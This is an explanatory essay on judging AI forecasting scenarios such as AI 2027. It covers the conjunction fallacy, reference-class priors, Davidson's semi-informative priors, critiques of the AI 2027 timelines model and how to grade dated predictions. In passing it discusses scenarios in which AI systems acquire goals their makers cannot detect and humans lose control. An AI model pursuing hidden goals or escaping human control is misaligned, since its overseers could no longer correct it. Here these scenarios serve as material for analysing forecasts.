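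The most likely finishing time in this example is also 19 months, not ten, because there are 120 ways to have three delays and only one way to have none. So a scenario that takes the most likely step at every point can end well before the most likely date, which is itself often earlier than the median.

Using the typical time for each step doesn't help either, because that is still one month. The writer needs the average time, which includes the occasional delay and comes to 1.9 months per step, or 19 months in all.

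Surprises can also speed things up, but usually by less than they slow things down. A lucky breakthrough can save at most the month that a step would have taken, while a bad surprise can add years. MIRI's list of possible surprises includes heavy tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan, a company chief who turns out to be a criminal, and strict regulation. The essay calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" and puts the end of the most likely story in late 2027, but the median end date around 2030 or 2031.

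Adding surprises doesn't fully solve the problem. A Taiwan blockade would have given *AI 2027* a more realistic amount of chaos, but the story would then have depended on one more event that probably won't happen. Lifland explained that the team did include a few drastic events. A writer could instead leave a gap of a year or two and say that something unforeseen happened. This would improve the dates, but it would read oddly in a story.

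The essay's author still agreed with much of the story and thought 2028 was the most likely year for humans to lose control.

### Why detail persuades

People mostly don't judge how probable a story is by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Marcus was reminded of Linda, the subject of the best-known experiment on the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first.

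The two psychologists explained this by representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a picture. A feminist bank teller fits the picture of Linda better than a bank teller does. Knowing statistics gave limited protection. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements, 36% still made the mistake. When a small group of doctoral students in decision science ranked a list of eight statements that included these two, 85% made it. Doctors made a similar mistake about symptoms 91% of the time.

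Adding a cause or motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The version with the motive makes a better story, but it is less probable because he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

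The experiment closest to scenario writing took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% (a geometric mean, which stops a few large answers from dominating). The second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though its scenario added a condition.

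The effect was smaller for a question about American oil consumption. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in consumption in 1983, but a 0.36% chance to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students who answered similar questions gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

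Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the Poland result to people who predict the future of technology, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. It also notes that each forecaster in that experiment saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

But the results don't show which group was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made a remote event seem too likely, or the forecasters who saw only the word "suspension" may have failed to think of Poland, making their 0.14% too low. A forecaster who hadn't considered an invasion would be right to raise her estimate when someone mentioned it. Defenders of *AI 2027* can similarly argue that readers underestimated the danger because they had never thought of a way it could happen. But this defence works once for each new route, because after readers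 have thought of the route, more detail about it should only lower their estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way to judge probability. One reason was that people think an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This applies to hopeful scenarios as well as frightening ones. In *AI 2040* the treaty succeeds through a series of sensible decisions, and a reader can't easily picture the many ways it could collapse.

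People tend to overestimate a scenario's probability when they read it as a story, and to underestimate it when they break the scenario into stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages. It would be reasonable to try both methods, and to distrust both estimates if one is thousands of times the other.

### Imagining and unpacking

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. Before the 1976 American election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season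 game, though the two groups' predictions of its season record didn't differ in the same way.

Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it's easier to imagine. If that carries over to AI scenarios, imagining the ending would be enough to make it seem more likely, and the team's research supplements wouldn't prevent this. But an AI takeover is unlike the events these students imagined, which were familiar and had two obvious outcomes.

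Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed a broader explanation, support theory, which they published in 1994. In this theory people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description into its parts usually raises its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. "Something will delay the project" has less support than "illness, a strike, a lawsuit or something else will delay the project", though both describe the same event. Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "it doesn't" a support of 9, so the judged probability is 10%. If a list of possible catastrophes doubles the support for the first,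 the probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. Listing ways people could avoid a catastrophe would lower it again. This gives a psychological reason, as well as the mathematical one, to compare stories at equal detail.

Tetlock found that working through scenarios could inflate experts' probabilities too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts consider possible futures for countries such as Canada. As they worked through more ways each future could come about, their probabilities rose until they added up to more than 100%, although only one of the futures could happen. Foxes, normally the better forecasters, overestimated more than hedgehogs, probably because they were more willing to take each new story seriously. An open-minded reader of AI scenarios may make the same mistake. If she read about a takeover, a stall and a treaty one at a time, she could find each 50% likely and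 notice the problem only when she added the numbers up.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. Gigerenzer (1991) attacked the research programme behind them, both its list of biases and its explanations. He held that probability theory is about how often things happen in a long series of cases, so a judgement about one woman's job can't violate it. He also argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", and that many of the errors disappear when people answer questions about frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the argument through to 1996, when the two sides exchanged replies in the same journal issue.

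Wording explains some of the results but not all. In one experiment that didn't mention probability, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. With real money at stake, 65% of 125 students chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had more green.

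Judging a detailed scenario more probable than one of its parts is a mistake, even if there is no correct probability for a single event such as superintelligence by December 2027. Every future with both superintelligence and a leaked memo is a future with superintelligence, so nobody should pay more for a ticket that wins only if both happen than for one that needs only superintelligence.

Gigerenzer was right that frequencies help, as Tversky and Kahneman had found themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 surveyed men belonged to each group, only 25% did so. The figure fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

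Readers can use the same method on a scenario. The sceptical reader with the 4.8% estimate can imagine 1,000 futures that start from today. AI greatly speeds up AI research in 400 of them. In 120 of those 400, the systems acquire goals that their makers can't detect, and in 48 of those 120, the people in charge press on. She can see at once that the 48 are part of the 120, and that adding a leak to the *New York Times* can only make the group smaller. She also has to judge each step within the futures where the earlier steps happened, as the chain rule requires.

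### Can scenarios make people less sure?

Some evidence suggests that working with scenarios improves judgement. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a large forecasting tournament, trained volunteers for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the scenario training taught people to question their assumptions, identify what was driving events, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure that their probabilities added up to 100%. Collins considers the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

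That result gives only limited support to *AI 2027*, because reading one long story by someone else is different from what the volunteers did. They considered several outcomes for each question and had to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which Tetlock's earlier experts had failed to do.

Paul Schoemaker, who studied business planning, argued in 1993 that scenarios use one bias to correct another. People are usually too sure that the future will resemble the present. A detailed story makes a different future seem more probable than it is, and so widens the range of futures they take seriously. This works only if people read stories that describe different futures. Someone who reads *AI 2027* alone may become too sure of the future it describes. It would be better to read it alongside the Centre for Future Generations' story of slow adoption, though that story would have to be written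 in as much detail.

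## Where does the prior come from, and what evidence should move it?

The sceptical reader's 40% chance that AI will greatly speed up AI research was invented. A real reader needs a basis for that number, and people who call *AI 2027* "unlikely on priors" often don't explain where their priors came from. One method is to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how often the event happened. A couple who want to know whether a builder will finish their house by June can ask how many of his last twenty houses he finished on time.

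Most people would choose the same twenty houses. AI resembles many different sets of past cases, though, and they give very different answers.

### Four places to look

Some people base their prior on past forecasts about AI. They argue that researchers promised thinking machines long ago and didn't deliver them, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked whether the record is that bad, relying on the organization's own review of the history. The review found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow jobs. On this account, hopes for human-level AI were clearly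 excessive in only one period, which is too small a sample to settle much.

Others start from past predictions of doom. Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have been around to record a success. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are better evidence. Karnofsky also considered the many people who have claimed that their cause had global stakes, most of whom must have been wrong. He answered that readers should check whether the arguments about AI are better than the arguments for those other causes. That is reasonable, but it means that this reference class can't settle the matter alone.

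The record of economic growth supports opposite priors, depending on how far back one looks. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, so a sudden jump looks very unlikely. Over the whole of history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth (defined in another Open Philanthropy report as more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warned against putting too much weight on the projection, and said that recent steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI before 2036.

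Finally, a reader can extend a trend in AI itself, such as METR's time horizons. This gives the earliest dates, but it is barely a prior, because the trend is also the main evidence for the timelines in *AI 2027*. A reader who starts from the trend has already counted that evidence and shouldn't raise her probability again when *AI 2027* cites it.

### What "outside view" has come to mean

People often call a prior from a reference class the "outside view", and contrast it with an "inside view" based on the details of the case. Four years before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Kokotajlo, asked people to stop using both terms. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) opens with the claim that because no one has seen an AGI takeoff, people must use the outside view to understand one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because people could count how takeoffs went only if there had already been many.

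"Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Kokotajlo had since heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea was too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

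He complained that the other methods have a good reputation they don't deserve. Research on forecasting supports counting similar cases, but that doesn't justify trusting a feeling that AI takeover sounds like science fiction, even if the feeling turns out to be right. He noted that "on priors" has much the same problem, since the prior may come from data or from intuition.

A reviewer on the forum thought Kokotajlo had gone too far in proposing to taboo the term "outside view", since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody gives up those words. The reviewer wanted people to pause and say which method they meant, and reported that the slogan "taboo outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the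 reviewer's milder version very sensible but stood by his own. He and the reviewer agree that a person who finds a scenario unlikely should be able to say which cases, trend or feeling the judgement rests on.

### A prior from seventy years of failure

Kokotajlo's example of the term used properly was Tom Davidson's report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

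He began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. By 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which isn't credible given how long ambitious research takes.

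Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson called *v* the number of virtual successes. It controls how quickly failures change the estimate. A high *v* means the person is confident in the original estimate and changes it slowly. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The formula is easy to interpret when *v* is 1, because a first-year chance of 1/*N* then implies a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years.

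His central choice was 1 in 300 (*N* = 300). After 70 years without success since 1956 (*n* = 70), the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%. The chance over the next *k* years is *k* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1), or 2.6% for the ten years to the end of 2036 and 17% for the 74 years to the end of the century.

The annual chance of AGI started at 0.33%, so seventy years of failure have lowered it by less than a fifth. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it didn't arrive in decades. So people who justify a tiny probability by saying "they've been trying since the fifties" are mostly relying on a belief they would have held in 1956, before anyone had failed.

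So nearly everything depends on the 300, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

| What AGI is compared to | Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 0.27% to 0.83% |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 0.59% |
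| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 0.50% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 0.42% |

He considered the ambitious technologies the most informative class. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, but such a list leaves out fields that failed. The mathematical conjectures had the best data but the least in common with AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak. He preferred a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. Those outer limits imply chances of 0.03% and 0.83% for next year, which differ by a factor of about 25.

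### Counting computing power instead of years

A calendar year may be the wrong thing to count, because AI researchers do far more in a year now than they did in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. He used percentages because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, even to within a factor of a thousand, so growth from 1 unit to 10 should count as much as growth from 10 to 100. Each tenfold increase contains about 231 trials.

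He started from the amount of computing one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much, and the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Multiplying the two gives nearly 18 tenfold increases, or about 4,100 failed trials.

He then converted his chance of 1 in 300 per year into a chance per trial. He assumed that effort in a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, as American research had for most of a century. He also assumed that doubling all the research ever done on AI helps about as much as doubling computing power five times. He based this rough figure on how fast better algorithms had cut the computing needed to recognise images. With these assumptions, the chance on the first trial is about 1 in 6,300, and an ordinary year of effort is worth about 21 trials.

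Recent years have each contained many more than 21 trials. Davidson expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and considered two prices for the largest training run in 2036. The average year in that period contains about 48 trials if the run costs $100 million and about 92 if it costs $100 billion, so each year counts as two to four ordinary ones. If growth is steady, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 0.45% at the lower price and 0.83% at the higher one, compared with 0.27% when we count calendar years. From Davidson's starting point of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from about 4% to 7% or 13%. He settled on 15% for this method, mostly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date for serious efforts.

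For his overall estimate, he gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researchers' work and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Some readers reject the framework. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, denied that there is any clear "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the result useless. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. Whether a trial lasts a month or a year makes no real difference if you set the first-trial probability so that, say, the chance of success in the first twenty years is 10%, but you still have to choose that 10%.

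A greater weakness is that the framework ignores how capable AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. That reason weakens as AI systems improve, and at some point the omission makes the estimates too low. The prior is useful for someone who would otherwise start at one in a million, but it's a poor final estimate once they have seen what the systems can do.

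### The case against living at a special time

We get a much lower prior if we ask how likely it is that anyone alive today would witness the most important events in history. In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued against the view that we live at the most influential time ever, when a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. One of his two arguments is that this view is extremely improbable before we look at the evidence. *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to him, explains that on this argument we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the people who will ever live. If there will be an astronomical number of them, only a very small share can live at the most influential time.

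His other argument is that people's ability to influence events has been growing, and that if the trend continues, later generations will have more influence than we do. He accepted some evidence on the other side, including today's unusually fast economic growth. But according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he thought this evidence was too weak to outweigh these arguments.

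Karnofsky took the low prior seriously and said a similar argument had once been his biggest source of hesitation. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

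But we already know that this century isn't a random one. If people or their descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we live near the beginning, when choices could have the largest effects. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and Karnofsky calculated that it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about 80 more centuries. He thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century.

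He himself gave this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, so he still had a burden of proof. To move from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15%, he would need evidence about 180 times as probable if the claim is true as if it's false. To reach 30%, he would need evidence about 430 times as probable.

Even a very low prior of this kind would apply to only part of an AI scenario. One reader pointed out to Karnofsky that "transformative AI will arrive this century" and "this is the most important century" are different claims. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and several revolutions of that size could follow. MacAskill's argument therefore counts against the endings of *AI 2027*, in which humanity's whole future is decided within a few years. It has little bearing on whether an AI system will soon write code better than the best engineer, since that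 needn't be the most influential event in history.

### How easily evidence overcomes a tiny prior

People encounter evidence with ratios much larger than 430 every day, even though 430 sounds high. Mark Xu's short post *Strong Evidence is Common* gives the example of someone asking his name. Before he answered, the odds that a stranger was called Mark Xu were at best one to a million. Afterwards, the person would probably have bet at twenty to one that his driving licence said "Mark Xu".

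The rule for such changes is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Getting from one in a million to twenty to one takes a ratio of 20 million, which Xu provided by saying two words. He concluded that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but such evidence may be more common than people think.

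By the same rule, a reader who starts from Davidson's 0.27% for next year could still reach 20%, given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 92. Scott Alexander's estimate of the chance that events move as fast as they do in *AI 2027* is roughly 20%.

Several people thought Xu drew his conclusion too quickly. One replied that strong evidence often makes an absurd idea worth considering, but much more rarely makes a plausible idea nearly certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, a licence can't make you more than 99.9% sure who you are talking to. Another pointed out that pieces of evidence are rarely independent. Hearing Xu give his name a second time adds very little, because whatever explains the first answer probably explains the second. *Weak evidence is common*, a reply on LessWrong, observed that people can meet strong evidence many times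 a day and still meet weak evidence far more often.

The most useful reply for judging scenarios quoted MacAskill's distinction between an unlikely claim and a "fishy" one. When someone deals out a shuffled pack of cards, every order is equally improbable. But if the cards come out in perfect order from two to ace, suit by suit, the result is fishy because it has a good alternative explanation, which is that the dealer didn't shuffle.

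MacAskill thought the claim that we live at a uniquely important time is fishy in this way. People like to think their own time matters most, and clever people who share that belief would write persuasive arguments for it whether or not it was true. Xu's claim about his name had no such rival explanation, because hardly anyone says he is called Mark Xu when he isn't. So before we let a scenario's research move us by a factor of 92, we need to ask how likely the team was to produce that research if early superintelligence isn't coming.

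### Is the model behind the 2027 date such evidence?

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* looks like strong evidence because it has a methodology section, graphs and code that runs thousands of simulations to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the code and published a critique almost as long as the forecast's write-up. The physicist had been content to ignore the scenario, but it kept spreading.

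Many of the objections concern the shape of the curve used in one of the forecast's two methods. This method extends METR's time horizon from its level in early 2025, when AI systems could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The team gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Sixteen doublings, which bring the horizon to about eight working years, take 37 months on this curve, compared with 72 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

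The doubling times on the faster curve shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. The physicist noted that even if the horizon started at a billionth of a second and a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict the coder's arrival by then. Another reader ran a simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

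The physicist also compared the curve with past data, because a curve that behaves absurdly at its far end can still be a good guide for a few years. METR had only 11 data points. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the two fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team's curves fitted the past less well than either. Running the model backwards also implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

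The write-up and the code didn't always match either. For its preferred method, the team described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to find when AI would match the best humans on them. But the simulation used date ranges that each forecaster had chosen by hand. The physicist at first called this a falsehood, then apologised for the word after finding the ranges in a table in the write-up, but still complained that readers would misunderstand. A popular graph of "AI 2027's prediction" didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%.

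Lifland and Kokotajlo responded to the critique by paying the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and promising to fix most of them. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model. He also agreed to delete one of the team's arguments that progress is accelerating, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If that delay used to be longer, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was.

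They didn't accept the conclusion. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, said their forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world, and challenged others to do better. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but later crossed this out and said it plausibly would. Lifland had meanwhile updated the model, partly by treating the 10% as uncertain, and the median date for a superhuman coder under his preferred method had moved later, to 2030.

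Another critic argued that the model mainly returns the forecasters' intuitions. The forecasters guess how long each remaining step will take, and the simulation adds up the guesses and draws a smooth graph of the total. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They said this can't be avoided, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. One such intuition is that AI systems that can do long, difficult tasks with clear feedback won't find vague tasks much harder. If that is wrong, the remaining steps could take decades.

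So the model is weak evidence about the date. Suppose this team had a 90% chance of publishing a model pointing to the late 2020s if AGI was about to arrive, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a prior of 0.27% to 0.4%. The 90% and 60% are invented, but it's hard to choose plausible values that give a ratio close to 92.

METR's measurements are better evidence, because the team didn't produce them and they could easily have shown slow progress. The physicist drew six curves through them, each with a justification for ignoring the points it missed. On five of the curves, AI reached the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder at dates between mid-2026 and 2035. On the sixth, progress stalled and AI never reached them. The physicist endorsed none of the curves and pointed out that most share the assumption that current trends will continue. The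 measurements are therefore too weak to show whether a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 or 2033, but they make one within ten years much more plausible.

The team also asked what people should base decisions on if its model was too poor. The physicist declined to offer another forecast and recommended plans that would hold up even if the planners were badly wrong about AI.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

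A more radical objection implies that every model of this kind is worthless. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Someone in 1850 who could describe the theory of relativity in full would already have discovered it. If AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, the argument goes, nobody can say when it will come.

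This is a good reason to distrust a story that describes how a future breakthrough works, but a weaker reason to distrust a predicted date, since people can often estimate how frequently discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. For example, nobody can write down next year's mathematical proofs today, but Davidson estimates from past results that about one open conjecture in 170 will be resolved in a given year. The argument also doesn't apply if AGI needs only larger versions of existing methods, which people dispute.

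If the argument works, it also works against confident denial. Someone who says that AI certainly won't automate research by 2035 is also predicting what people will and won't discover. This is easy to overlook. The physicist warned how hard it is to predict where AI is going, then expressed confidence that AI can't improve itself explosively through better software alone. That may be right, but it's a claim about what future researchers will find. Someone who thinks discoveries are unpredictable should spread her probability over a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

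### Published forecasts as starting points

A reader who doesn't want to build a prior can borrow somebody else's, as long as she checks what event it refers to. These forecasts are for four different events:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI automates essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 |
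| Projection of long-run economic growth | Explosive growth of the world economy | Between 2043 and 2065 |
| Lifland's revised model, 2025 | A superhuman coder | Median 2030 |

Lifland's date is by far the earliest, partly because his event is the easiest to achieve. An AI system could write code better than any engineer and still be unable to run a laboratory or manage a company. Someone could consistently accept both his 2030 and the growth projection's 2043 if she thinks automated coding will take more than a decade to change the whole economy.

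Davidson and Karnofsky differ for another reason. Davidson's figures leave out almost everything known about AI systems, while Karnofsky's include what he had learned about them. Karnofsky quotes Davidson's best guess for 2060 as 13%, and himself gives about 50% for a slightly easier event. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 is enough to move 13% to 50%, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

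Both sets of figures date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. A reader who uses Davidson's can count the progress since then as new evidence, but one who uses Lifland's can count only progress from mid-2025 onward, because he had already counted what came before.

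## How much should a dated claim change our view when it is tested?

Supporters of *AI 2027* can point to claims that came true in 2025, and sceptics can answer that almost anyone could have made them. To judge how much these correct predictions should change her view, a reader can use Bayes' rule, as in Mark Xu's example, and multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio of each result.

Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance to the fast-progress hypothesis that AI will develop roughly on the schedule of *AI 2027*, including the takeoff. Her odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. She then checks a dated claim from the story, which she thinks had a 70% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is right and a 50% chance if it's wrong. If the claim came true, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. Her new odds are 1.4 to 19, a probability of 6.9%.

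If five independent claims of this kind come true, she multiplies her odds by 1.4 five times, or by about 5.4 in total. This raises her probability from 5% to 22%.

A single bold claim can change her view more than all five. If a claim had a 60% chance of coming true under the hypothesis and only a 6% chance otherwise, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises her probability for the hypothesis from 5% to 34%.

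For a miss, she compares how likely the claim was to fail if the hypothesis is right with how likely it was to fail if the hypothesis is wrong. The ordinary claim fails 30% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 50% if it's wrong, a ratio of 0.6. The bold claim fails 40% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 94% if it's wrong, a ratio of about 0.43.

| | Chance of a hit if the hypothesis is right | Chance of a hit if it is wrong | 5% becomes, after a hit | 5% becomes, after a miss |
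|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 70% | 50% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Bold claim | 60% | 6% | 34% | 2.2% |

Five ordinary misses in a row would lower her probability to 0.4%. Three hits and two misses would leave it at 4.9%, almost exactly where it started, although many people would call three out of five a good score. Three is halfway between the 2.5 hits she expected on average if the hypothesis was wrong and the 3.5 she expected if it was right.

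Anyone who raises their estimate after a hit also has to lower it after a miss. Jessica Dai, who interviewed Saffron Huang for Reboot, doubted that forecasters would do this. If something that *AI 2027* placed in November 2025 failed to happen, she expected people to reply that the general trend still fit the story. But if a miss is equally likely whether the story is right or wrong, so is a hit, and neither should change anyone's mind. Dai thought some AI critics did the same in reverse, pointing to each new model's remaining mistakes and saying that nothing had changed.

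The *AI 2027* team has mostly not behaved as she feared. It published its misses. In 2025 it moved its expected dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again.

### What the other side expected

A correct prediction supports a view only to the extent that people with rival views expected it to be wrong, so it helps to know what they expected. We have a partial record for 2025 because the website AI Digest asked forecasters a set of dated questions about AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

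Two results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) show why such a record matters. The scenario predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's forecasters predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue, so the scenario's accuracy here distinguishes it from other people's expectations. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, both the scenario and the forecasters were too optimistic, so the scenario's error gives little reason to prefer the forecasters' view of AI.

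Even the accurate revenue forecast is better evidence about how well AI sells than about takeoff, since revenue could grow this fast without AI ever automating research.

The other early chapters have this problem too, since they mostly extend existing trends. Someone who expects the trends to continue for two years and then flatten would predict nearly the same things. If she gives a typical early claim a 90% chance and a believer in takeoff gives it 95%, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favor of takeoff. Ten independent correct predictions would then raise a 5% probability of takeoff to only about 8%.

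*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the predictions for mid-2025 had largely come true, about a month late, and concluded that people shouldn't dismiss such scenarios. These were the easiest predictions to verify, as it conceded, and probably among the easiest to make.

A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, things carry on normally until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly goes from good test scores to doing most office work. The first story can come true without the second. The blog had argued that people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and people who expect something messier make the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could show which group was right before then, and the blogger changed the sentence to say that their predictions "do not diverge much". Lifland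 expected useful evidence to appear early, but worried that none of it would be obvious enough to change people's minds.

Some evidence of this kind came in November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

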